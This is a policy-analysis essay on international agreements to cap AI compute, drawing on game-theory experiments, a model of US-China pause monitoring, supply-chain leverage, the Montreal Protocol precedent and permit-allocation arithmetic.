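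Evidence from real agreements on the trade-off between depth and participation is mixed. The International Plant Protection Convention, which had 81 members when Barrett wrote, requires little more than a national office that issues standard certificates, while a regional plant agreement with 22 members gives a committee much more power. But in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) think the idea of one simple trade-off is probably misleading, because a treaty can be deep in some ways and shallow in others. For example, a compute cap might combine a very precise ceiling with weak penalties.

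Whether a treaty is the first or a later one may also matter. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states with different preferences settle for shallower terms in their first trade agreement, but that this trade-off should not appear in follow-up deals. If compute agreements work similarly, a first treaty among very unequal states would probably be weak, but later ones need not be.

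### Experiments with unequal players

Most experiments on this question use a collective-risk game. Players start with some money and decide over several rounds how much to put into a common pot, as *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* explains. They keep their remaining money if the pot reaches a target, but risk losing it if the pot falls short.

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) used this game to test the effects of inequality and communication. They put 240 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds a player could pay in €0, €2 or €4. If the group's total was below €120 at the end, there was a 50% chance that everyone would lose the rest of their money.

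A computer made the choices for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it contributed €2 per round for each player. In the unequal groups, it contributed €4 per round for three players and nothing for the other three, which left the first three ("poor") with €28 each and the others ("rich") with €40 each. Twice during the game, half the groups could also make non-binding pledges about how much they planned to give.

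| Groups that reached the target | Equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| Without pledges | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made success less likely, and pledges seem to have removed most of the disadvantage. But each version had only ten groups, so the results are uncertain. Even if inequality made no difference, a gap as big as the one between five and two would occur by chance about one time in three.

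The unequal groups may have had trouble because an equal split of the remaining contributions gave poor players no financial reason to cooperate. After the third round, every group still needed €84, or €14 per player. In an equal group, a player who paid that would keep €20, compared with an average of €17 if everyone stopped paying and took their chances. A poor player in an unequal group would keep €14 by paying and average €14 by taking the risk. The group therefore needed the rich players to pay more, and in the successful groups they generally did. If each rich player paid €20 and each poor player paid €8, everyone would finish with €20.

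Milinski, Röhl and Marotzke (2011) put rich and poor players in groups together and gave some groups an intermediate target as well as the final one. Rich players were willing to make up for poor players' missing contributions when they faced an intermediate target. The counterpart for a cap would be early deadlines for members to act, with immediate consequences for missing them.

In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the players in each group had either equal or unequal amounts of money. In the unequal groups, poorer players gave significantly more than richer ones, sometimes twice as much. A group can therefore reach its target even when its rich players do less than their share. Under a compute cap, however, poorer states can't make up for an investor state that keeps training.

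Other experiments support the finding on communication. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Committed free riders didn't change their behaviour, but cooperative players became less likely to give up when their group fell behind. Students also gave substantially more to a climate campaign when other players could see what they gave, in an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues that *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* reviews.

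Students playing for €40 are a poor substitute for governments. A minister spends other people's money, answers to a parliament and may have left office before the danger arrives. The players also gained nothing from each other's losses, whereas a state that gives up compute may worry most about who gets ahead. Every player could put money in the pot, but in an experiment closer to a compute cap, one or two players would create the danger and the others could only pay them to stop.

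The players also knew the target and the odds. Milinski and colleagues varied the odds in a 2008 version of the game. Half the groups succeeded when failure carried a 90% chance of losing everything, but none did when the chance was 10%. Governments disagree about the odds of an AI disaster by at least that much. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) varied how precisely players knew the target. Most groups avoided disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only a wide range. Nobody knows how much compute would make a model dangerous, so talks on a cap would be closer to the game with a wide range.

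## Would an agreement among the few largest investors be enough?

An agreement between the United States and China might be enough for a year or two, if each could catch the other cheating. The two countries have about 82% of the world's AI compute, so most others have little for a cap to limit. A longer pause would depend more on states outside the agreement, because some supply the chipmakers and others could host training that the two countries had given up. Trump and Xi met twice this autumn but agreed to no limits on their own countries' chips, so the evidence comes from models with assumed numbers, supply-chain data, published treaty designs and a recent dispute over shipping.

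### A pause between two countries

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leader and a follower in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Both countries stop trying to make their AI more capable but continue their safety research, and either could cheat in secret. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because at first 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

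In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and the country it deceives gets 0.6. If the deceived country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get the 1.0 from racing.

Cheating must not pay. If inspectors catch a cheater in time with probability p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which equals the 2.5 from cooperating when p is 32%. Both countries must also prefer paying for the inspections to racing. Since cooperation beats racing by 1.5, neither will pay more than that. The agreement can work only if some level of monitoring, m, satisfies both conditions:

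*0.383 ÷ w ≤ m ≤ 1.5 ÷ k*

In these limits, m is the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme, w is the number of months the victim has in which to respond, and k is the cost of each unit of monitoring. The figure 0.383 corresponds to a 32% chance of detection within w months. Gan sets k at 27, so the two limits meet when w is 6.9 months. If the victim has less time, any monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

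When the pause starts, there are 12 months to respond, but that time shrinks because both countries keep installing chips and their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips to run on, so it catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost (racing = 1.0) |
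|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last until month 31.8, near the end of the planned three-year pause. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree to pause. If the victim needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

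A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. By the same formulas, this would cost each country 5.2 at the start of the pause, for a gain of only 1.5. A government that cared mainly about preventing a catastrophe might therefore find the agreement far too weak.

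Gan chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them, and the dates depend heavily on them. In another version, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At first, the leader would rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to respond is not credible. Six months of safety research lower the risk enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk of catastrophe is 28% instead, the two countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost immediately. The dates are harder to trust than the general result, which is that the time available to respond to cheating shrinks if chips keep accumulating during a pause.

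### Near-equals have less time

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even if it started six months behind. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than the countries in Gan's example would pay for. They could agree only if monitoring were much cheaper.

The table gives several cases. The compute shares follow from Gan's assumption that four times as much compute doubles the speed of research.

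| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Months to catch up at the start | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| 7% | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
| 18% | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | never starts |
| 100% | 4.4 | never starts |

Gan does not say which row describes China. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, which would put China at 11% of the US amount, between the second and third rows. At that level, China would need about eight and a half months to catch up, and the agreement would last about six months.

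In Roussel and colleagues' model, nearly equal states also tend to race, but doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive because neither state can be confident of winning.

But inequality also gives the follower more reason to cheat. Gan's main example assumes that each country would end up with half the control over the future if they raced. If the leader instead expected 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from cheating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. A country with nine times its rival's compute would presumably expect more than half. So although a big American lead would give Washington more time to catch Chinese cheating, it would also make Beijing more tempted to cheat. Beijing would also have to accept staying behind for as long as the pause lasted, which it might refuse to do whatever it was offered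 in return.

### Can inspectors count and cap AI?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that monitoring would fail however much the United States and China spent on it. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, they say, but this wouldn't work for AI because the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing email "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also think China would sign a treaty and cheat while American courts made American companies obey. Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise.

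To enforce a compute cap, inspectors have to count chips and the computing they do. Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors can't count what a model might do, but they don't need to, because the cap limits training whether the model's owner wants legal briefs or phishing emails. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips. They want strict controls even on chips already in circulation, which nobody could enforce without knowing where those chips are.

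Their evidence of smuggling is a problem for both policies. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg answer that governments barely police these routes today and could do much better. If they are right, a treaty's inspectors could also police these routes better than governments do now.

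In one respect, a treaty does require more of inspectors than export controls, which work if the chips never reach China. To verify a cap on training, someone has to find out what a rival's chips are doing inside buildings that the rival may consider secret. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe the science of verification as "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

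Dodge and Hochberg's predictions about cheating are harder to test. Gan's model already assumes that each country will cheat if it benefits from doing so, and it needs only a modest chance of detection. But it also assumes that every detection is correct and public, whereas a government caught cheating would probably deny it and accuse the inspectors of spying.

The historical record of compliance is mixed. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating on later agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles banned by their 1987 treaty, but the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a new missile that violated it. A compute pause half as long as that treaty would still last several times longer than the one in Gan's main example.

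Their claim that China is eager for limits, because it is behind and plans to ignore them, looks weaker after events in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer. A government that saw limits as an easy way to hold back its rival might have welcomed the call. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position could change if its own companies' models showed signs of catastrophic risk.

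### Where the training could go

Even if the United States and China could monitor each other perfectly, developers might move their training to countries outside the pact. This leakage matters a great deal if one reckless project is enough to cause a catastrophe. In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe after a two-year pause by both countries is 7% if whoever finishes first can make everyone else's AI safe, but 79% if the second country's programme instead carries on until it finishes too. A third programme outside the pact would pose the same problem.

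The rest of the world has about 18% of AI compute, or around 3.6 million of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. That would be enough for dozens of clusters, each able to carry out a training run nearly as large as Grok 4's. American companies own some of these chips, so a pact that bound companies wherever they build would cover more of them than one that applied only on American and Chinese soil. But it would not cover chips owned by Emirati or Indian companies.

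MIRI, whose researchers drafted the strictest of the proposed caps, lists several ways that leaving countries out could undermine an agreement. Members could secretly move research to unmonitored countries. Researchers could emigrate, and since few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful would matter. Countries outside the agreement could also develop better algorithms, which would let them train dangerous models on fewer chips. Their companies would have lower costs because they wouldn't have to follow the rules, so competitors would lobby their own governments to leave the agreement or never join.

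Leakage also gives states without compute a new reason to stay out. Before the cap, a country with no chips had nothing to lose by joining. Suppose such a country, with a yearly output of $50 billion, attracts data centres that the cap has driven from the United States, and they bring in $500 million a year in tax and electricity revenue. Joining would then cost it 1% of its output every year, and it would still share in the safety the pact provided if it stayed out.

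MIRI's main answer is to keep chips away from outsiders. Members would stop exporting AI chips and the machines that make them, and would check that nobody abroad was using members' clusters remotely. They would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere. MIRI expects outsiders' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete, but that could take years longer than the pause in Gan's main example.

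Under MIRI's proposal, countries that joined would also get access to the coalition's clusters for approved uses, and richer members would pay much of the cost of monitoring, which small countries might be unable to afford alone. A country that stayed out would face bans on its AI services and, if it seemed to be building superintelligence, sanctions and eventually sabotage.

### The countries that supply the chipmakers

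The United States and China could not on their own keep chips from outsiders, because other countries make most of the advanced ones. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated each part of the supply chain is, using the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

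| Input | Score | Where the main suppliers are |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Gallium | about 9,800 | China |
| Graphite processing | 8,649 | China |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | China |
| Cobalt refining | 6,241 | China |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | South Korea, United States |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | United States |

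The suppliers of these inputs have power because they can cut off the supply. Raising the price of one input would achieve little, because each is a small part of what a finished product costs. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and a single missing input can halt production. Japan also has some leverage, because its companies are major suppliers of silicon wafers and of the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits.

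The suppliers could also make a pause between the United States and China last longer. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks because both countries keep adding compute. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last until month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If the suppliers stopped deliveries and compute stopped growing, the time to respond would stay the same. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan may therefore matter more to a cap than many countries with data centres.

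However, these countries profit from the AI boom and would lose sales under a cap, even though few of them have large state-owned fleets of AI chips. Taiwan's government, for example, owns about 6% of the chipmaker TSMC.

They also cannot always decide for themselves what to sell. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in April 2026, would press allies to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. If the allies had not made progress within 150 days, the US would apply its own rules to foreign machines that use American software, technology or parts, according to Senator Kim's office. Congress later scaled the bill back, but the version described in Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* would still restrict sales to China of some older machines made by the Dutch firm ASML.

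The Dutch government objected, with its minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma calling "cooperation by force" undesirable, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. But on the same visit he formally brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the idea that Washington can align its allies' export controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous". So far the Dutch have used their position to resist tighter limits on compute or to stay on good terms with Washington. This is closer to the strategy Forethought recommends than to a campaign for a cap.

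The leverage could outlast most proposed pauses. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that put the half-life of these bottlenecks at five to ten years.

Minerals and energy give poorer countries much less bargaining power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but China refines it. Akimitsu finds that mineral reserves are less concentrated than refining, so other countries could eventually build refineries. A country with cheap electricity can attract a data centre, but it can't stop one by refusing to sell electricity, because the developer can build elsewhere.

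### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

The researchers who described the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power bets its future on one superpower, have also designed a treaty that middle powers could start themselves. It is meant to push the superpowers into accepting inspections like those in Scher and colleagues' draft, and it would work as follows:

1. Governments sign, but the treaty takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Nobody has to confront a superpower before then.
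2. Members control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty.
3. The treaty sets limits on AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and full economic isolation. All members impose them together, so that any retaliation falls on all of them.
4. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves.

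As more countries joined, staying out would put a country at a greater disadvantage. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have little choice but to join too.

The population requirement gives states without compute a real role. The 20 countries that signed the September call for control of frontier AI have roughly 15% of the world's output but only about 6% of its people. India alone could make up the population shortfall. Without India or China, the treaty would need several large countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Most of these governments have asked for more compute, and the treaty would require them to restrict American and Chinese AI services that their citizens already use.

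The trade controls would also work much better if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea joined. A coalition without them would have few AI exports to withhold, so it would have to rely mainly on closing its markets. The threat of self-defence is hard to believe when the targets are the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

One critic objected that the United States could press members one at a time. Even if the treaty spread the burden of retaliation across all members, the United States could offer each government a separate deal that made leaving early attractive. The treaty's designers agreed this was a good point and said they had not had time to address it in the first version. They suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. They also argued that a government would be hard to tempt away if it believed even the best outcome of the race was American world domination.

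Heavy penalties for leaving would probably make governments more reluctant to join. The point about conviction is stronger, but few governments have anything like that conviction today. The designers also accept that economic pressure may fail once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach, because it would tolerate enormous losses for a chance of winning.

A dispute at the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, shows how this kind of pressure can work. Its members have been negotiating a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which would cost Americans about $15 each a year by 2030. In April 2025 the United States walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against supporters, but 63 delegations still endorsed the plan (Zaritsky and Patrick, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, 2026). Washington then threatened sanctions and visa restrictions,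 and that October governments voted to postpone the decision for a year. They postponed it again on 4 December 2026, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

American pressure wasn't the only cause, since Saudi Arabia also opposed the charge and proposed the first delay. A middle-power treaty would be harder to block in one respect, because it could take effect without giving its opponents a vote. But it would threaten American companies with far larger losses than the shipping charge, so the retaliation would probably be harsher.

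The shipping dispute partly supports the designers' point about conviction. Tuvalu, which rising seas could make uninhabitable, still wants a charge, and its transport minister says the country may take the matter to the International Court of Justice. But Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and makes nothing the shipping industry needs.

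## What terms could bring both groups into one agreement?

Both groups might accept a cap that let investor states keep running most of their chips and gave everyone else a share of the compute, or of the money it earns. The members of the Montreal Protocol made a similar bargain over the ozone layer when they paid poorer countries to join and restricted trade with any country that stayed out. Every UN member now belongs to the treaty. The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes further than any other AI plan on sharing the gains, but it is a scenario rather than a draft treaty. The case for particular terms therefore depends on the ozone precedent and on calculations with invented numbers.

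### What negotiators could offer

| Instrument | Who bears the cost | Who gains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Taxpayers in the paying states | Governments that join | Parliaments have to keep voting for it |
| Guaranteed access to models or computing time | Chip owners, who give up some sales | Countries without chips | The owner can switch it off |
| Technology transfer | Companies that own the designs | Countries with the engineers to use them | It can make breaking the cap easier |
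| Trade measures against outsiders | Outsiders, and exporters inside the agreement | Members that fear losing business to outsiders | Members must control the supply |
| A longer timetable | Everyone, through added risk | Late builders | Algorithms improve during the delay |
| Tradable permits | States that use more than their share | States that use less | Agreeing on the shares |

Access may be the cheapest of these for an investor state to give. If chip owners set aside 5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips for countries that have none, that would be about a million chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, they would cost about $32 billion new, or a little over $6 billion a year if they lasted five years. A ceiling on training runs would lower the real cost further, because owners would need other uses for their chips.

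An agreement can also make access to advanced chips conditional on membership. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. An international agency would check the rules, promote research and share the benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Belfield points out that this approach suits chips better than nuclear equipment, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59.

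Technology transfer is harder to copy from earlier treaties. Countries that learned to make substitutes for CFCs had less reason to keep making CFCs, but learning to make AI chips would make it easier for a country to break a compute cap. Investor states could more safely share finished models and equipment for monitoring data centres, and help non-investor states use the models in hospitals and schools.

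### How Montreal combined money and trade

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol when negotiators finished it in September 1987, and it had about 30 members when it took effect in January 1989. China and India stayed out. They used few CFCs per person but expected to make many more refrigerators, and they saw no reason to pay for expensive substitutes to solve a problem that richer countries had caused.

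In June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries would contribute $160 million over the first three years, and up to $80 million more if other large countries joined, which in practice meant China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays only the extra cost of switching to substitutes, so a government that wants a new refrigerator factory still has to pay for most of it. Donors have contributed more than $4 billion since then, and members set a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, partly for newer gases.

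Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it was following the protocol's rules. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992, probably in large part because it feared losing its export markets.

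Membership has since grown to 198, including the EU. It is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the trade measures, especially since substitutes were also getting cheaper and the evidence of damage to the ozone layer was getting stronger. But China and India had asked for money, and joined soon after they got it.

The United States paid only about a quarter of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, or roughly $60 million of the first $240 million, for a treaty that its own environmental agency expected to bring it trillions of dollars in benefits. A poor country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, but if it gave up frontier AI it would have to rely on other countries' models or on older ones, so it might ask for much more compensation.

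Restrictions on chips could hurt outsiders more than the CFC ban did, because so few companies can make the chips. But the restrictions would work only if both the United States and China took part. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the US chip limits of January 2025 could push countries such as Malaysia, India and Indonesia towards a rival supply of AI led by China. A coalition without China would run the same risk.

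The Montreal Protocol also gave the countries receiving money a say in how the fund spent it. The fund's committee has seven members from recipient countries and seven from donor countries, and if they can't agree, a decision needs a majority in each group. Investor states might resist giving others that much control over chips, but they could accept it for a fund.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a recommendation for what governments should do. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the project estimated a 5% to 20% chance that something like it would happen.

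In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing chips to data centres that both can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI capability together. Other countries agree to follow the rules and in return get data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of future wealth, but almost no vote. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a writer who contributed to the scenario calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" and thinks the deal could work without them. That seems too dismissive of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, because the two superpowers would need those countries' companies in order to control the chip supply.

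The members agree to limit growth in their production of robots and compute to fourfold a year, according to a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong. The limit of one doubling a year that Rodriguez and Cox mention may instead describe economic growth. The world's compute grew 2.6-fold over the past year, so a fourfold cap is a limit only because the scenario assumes that AI and robots could by then build factories much faster. The United States may have 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s in 2032, about 250 times as many chips as Epoch AI counts worldwide today.

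Governments auction permits to companies, as Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. A robot permit costs around $200,000. At that price, the American robot allowance alone would be worth $16 trillion, and a dispute over 1% of it would involve $160 billion.

The LessWrong reviewer expects dividing the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. China has more robots than the United States, so the United States would object to shares based on what each country already has, while shares based on population would reduce China's lead. The United States leads in compute, so there China would be the one to object to shares based on existing holdings. The two countries could agree to use existing holdings for both, so that each kept its lead in one. However, the reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two, which would make that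 bargain harder to strike. The bargain would also do nothing for countries with few robots or chips.

Those countries would depend largely on American generosity. In Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the US government pays most of its permit revenue to American adults, starting at $45,000 each in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035. It also pays an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035, to each of about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China, which has its own AI boom. The $1,200 payments would total $4.8 trillion a year, more than 20 times what rich countries gave in development aid in 2024. But an American's payment would grow from about 37 times a foreigner's to 100 times.

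These payments are affordable only because US output in the scenario grows by more than 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, which would multiply it about 61 times over seven years. The LessWrong reviewer, who largely endorses the plan, thinks growth of 30% to 60% a year is more likely, which would multiply output between 6 and 27 times.

A few countries receive more because they host data centres. In hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, and both hosts receive payments, jobs and a share in the AI economy. The authors chose these places because each superpower could easily seize its rival's chips there. If the deal broke down, the owners would destroy the chips before they could be seized, so the host would lose its new industry while caught in a crisis.

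The plan also leaves open how members would settle disputes. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critic objects that members would decide whether a training practice was unsafe by a majority "weighted by bargaining clout", with no agreed procedure. One of the plan's authors replied that countries would have to muddle through case by case, and that this would still be better than the present situation. That may be enough for the United States and China, but it gives a country with little clout no way to enforce what others have promised it.

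### Dividing a fixed total

Suppose three countries own all the world's compute, 100 units in total, and agree to a cap of 80 units. Each permit allows a country to run one unit for a year. If they divide the permits by existing holdings, each country gets permits for 80% of its compute. If they divide them by population, the country with the most people gets the most permits, however few chips it owns.

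| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute held now | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Share of population | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Permits by holdings | 56 | 20 | 4 |
| Permits by population | 8 | 16 | 56 |
| Permits under an even blend | 32 | 18 | 30 |
| Payment if shared by population | Pays $48 billion | Pays $4 billion | Receives $52 billion |
| Payment under an even blend | Pays $24 billion | Pays $2 billion | Receives $26 billion |

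The payments are based on a permit price of $1 billion a year and on use staying in proportion to holdings. A runs 56 units, B runs 20 and C runs 4 whichever rule they choose, so the rule only changes who pays. If A receives only 8 permits, for example, its companies buy the other 48.

A prefers to divide permits by holdings because it would otherwise have to pay $48 billion a year to use chips it has already bought. Its government would argue that its companies took the financial risk. If permits were divided by holdings, C would have to switch off one of its five units and get nothing in return, though it did almost nothing to create the danger. Dividing permits by population would bring it $52 billion, which it could spend on computing or anything else.

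A bargain depends on how much A values the cap and how much C could earn without joining. Suppose the cap is worth $30 billion a year to A, after subtracting its losses from idle chips. A would accept a blend that gave population up to about 62% of the weight. Suppose also that C could earn $10 billion a year by staying out and hosting data centres that had left A, and that the cap would protect C from a catastrophe whether or not it joined. C would join if population got at least 19% of the weight. Any population weight between those figures would leave both better off, with A paying between about $9 billion and $30 billion.

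Trade measures would reduce the weight C needs in order to join. If members refused to sell chips to outsiders, and this cut C's earnings outside the cap to $2 billion, C would join for a weight of only 4%. That could save a deal if the cap were worth just $5 billion to A, because A would then accept a weight of at most 10%, which is enough for C only with the trade measures. But C would be joining partly because it had no good alternative, and it might leave as soon as it found another supplier.

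B has less reason to care, because its shares of compute and population are similar. China and the EU are in roughly that position. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Their shares of the world's population are about 4%, 17% and 5.5%. If countries divided permits by population, China and the EU would roughly break even, and nearly all the money would go from the United States to poorer countries. American negotiators would notice that China could support that rule at no cost to itself.

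Governments that run carbon markets have mostly avoided charging companies for every permit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), which proposes permits for AI companies as a way to save energy, notes that many of the leading schemes give permits away so that companies won't move somewhere with looser rules. One common method sets a company's free permits by multiplying its past emissions by a fraction that shrinks over time. Another gives each company permits for what it produces, at the rate an efficient producer would need. For AI, the second method could mean a fixed amount of compute for each million answers. This would reward efficiency but would not limit total compute well, because a company that served more customers would get more permits.

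Permits also suit only some caps. Countries could trade shares of the world's total compute, but selling the right to exceed a ceiling on training runs would defeat the ceiling's purpose. Even with a cap on total compute, the United States and China would each probably want to limit how many permits the other could buy.

### Would promises of future access be believed?

Countries without chips have good reason to doubt promises of access. COVAX, the Covid-19 vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. Rich countries had bought doses first, and India, COVAX's main supplier, stopped exports for much of the year.

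Access to AI could be even less secure, because a foreign company can cut off a model in seconds. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* discusses a fallback for middle powers, which is to build a frontier model together for about $500 billion. Poorer countries couldn't afford anything like that.

An investor state could make its promise more believable by putting chips in the recipient's territory or paying for several years in advance. One advantage of permits over a yearly gift is that C would own them from the start and could refuse to sell next year's if A didn't pay. They might also become more valuable. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI does all the essential work. In that model, the share of income going to the owners of compute and robots gradually rises towards 100%.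 If that happened, a fixed share of the permits would be worth far more than a fixed sum of money. But A could still leave the agreement, so C's permits would be secure only while A had an interest in keeping the cap.

### Would parliaments pay?

Paying $48 billion a year would be 600 times the ozone fund's first budgets, which came to $80 million a year. The US government opposed even that fund at first, but agreed after negotiators added a statement that it would set no precedent for other environmental problems. In 2014 the United States promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries deal with climate change, but had paid only $1 billion when President Trump stopped the payments in 2017.

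Plan A assumes that an alarmed president can carry out the deal quickly. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Congress controls spending, the Senate has to consent to treaties and private companies own the data centres. Permits would avoid the yearly vote on aid because companies would pay for them directly. But legislators would still have to approve the initial division of permits, and opponents could easily work out how much money would go abroad.

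Voters in host countries may also object. In thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), one reader, Kyle Corbitt, doubts that Canadians would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the reason was that the United States could easily invade Canada. Thezvi thinks this would not be an especially hard problem if the money was good enough. Payments could win over a finance ministry, but it's less clear that they would persuade people living next to a military target.

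### Would shares based on holdings encourage building?

Allocating permits in proportion to holdings would give countries a reason to build more compute before the chips are counted. If A added 10 units and the others added none, its share of the world's compute would rise from 70% to about 73%. Its allocation would rise from 56 permits to 58.2, a gain worth $2.2 billion a year. B would lose 1.8 permits and C would lose 0.4. If all three countries built 10% more, their shares would not change, so the spending would gain them no extra permits.

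Allocating permits half by compute holdings and half by population would halve the reward for building more compute, and allocating them by population alone would remove it. Counting holdings as of a date before the talks began would also remove the reward, if the members kept to that date. If they recounted every five years, the race to build would resume before each count.

Keeping one date forever would favour the countries that built first, even long after their original chips had worn out. The members could instead start with shares based on holdings and move towards an even blend over five years, about the working life assumed for the chips in the earlier examples. In the three-country case, A's payment would start at zero and rise by $4.8 billion each year, reaching $24 billion when its original chips were worth almost nothing. C would have to wait for most of its money, so it might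 ask for access to A's models and computing time from the first day.
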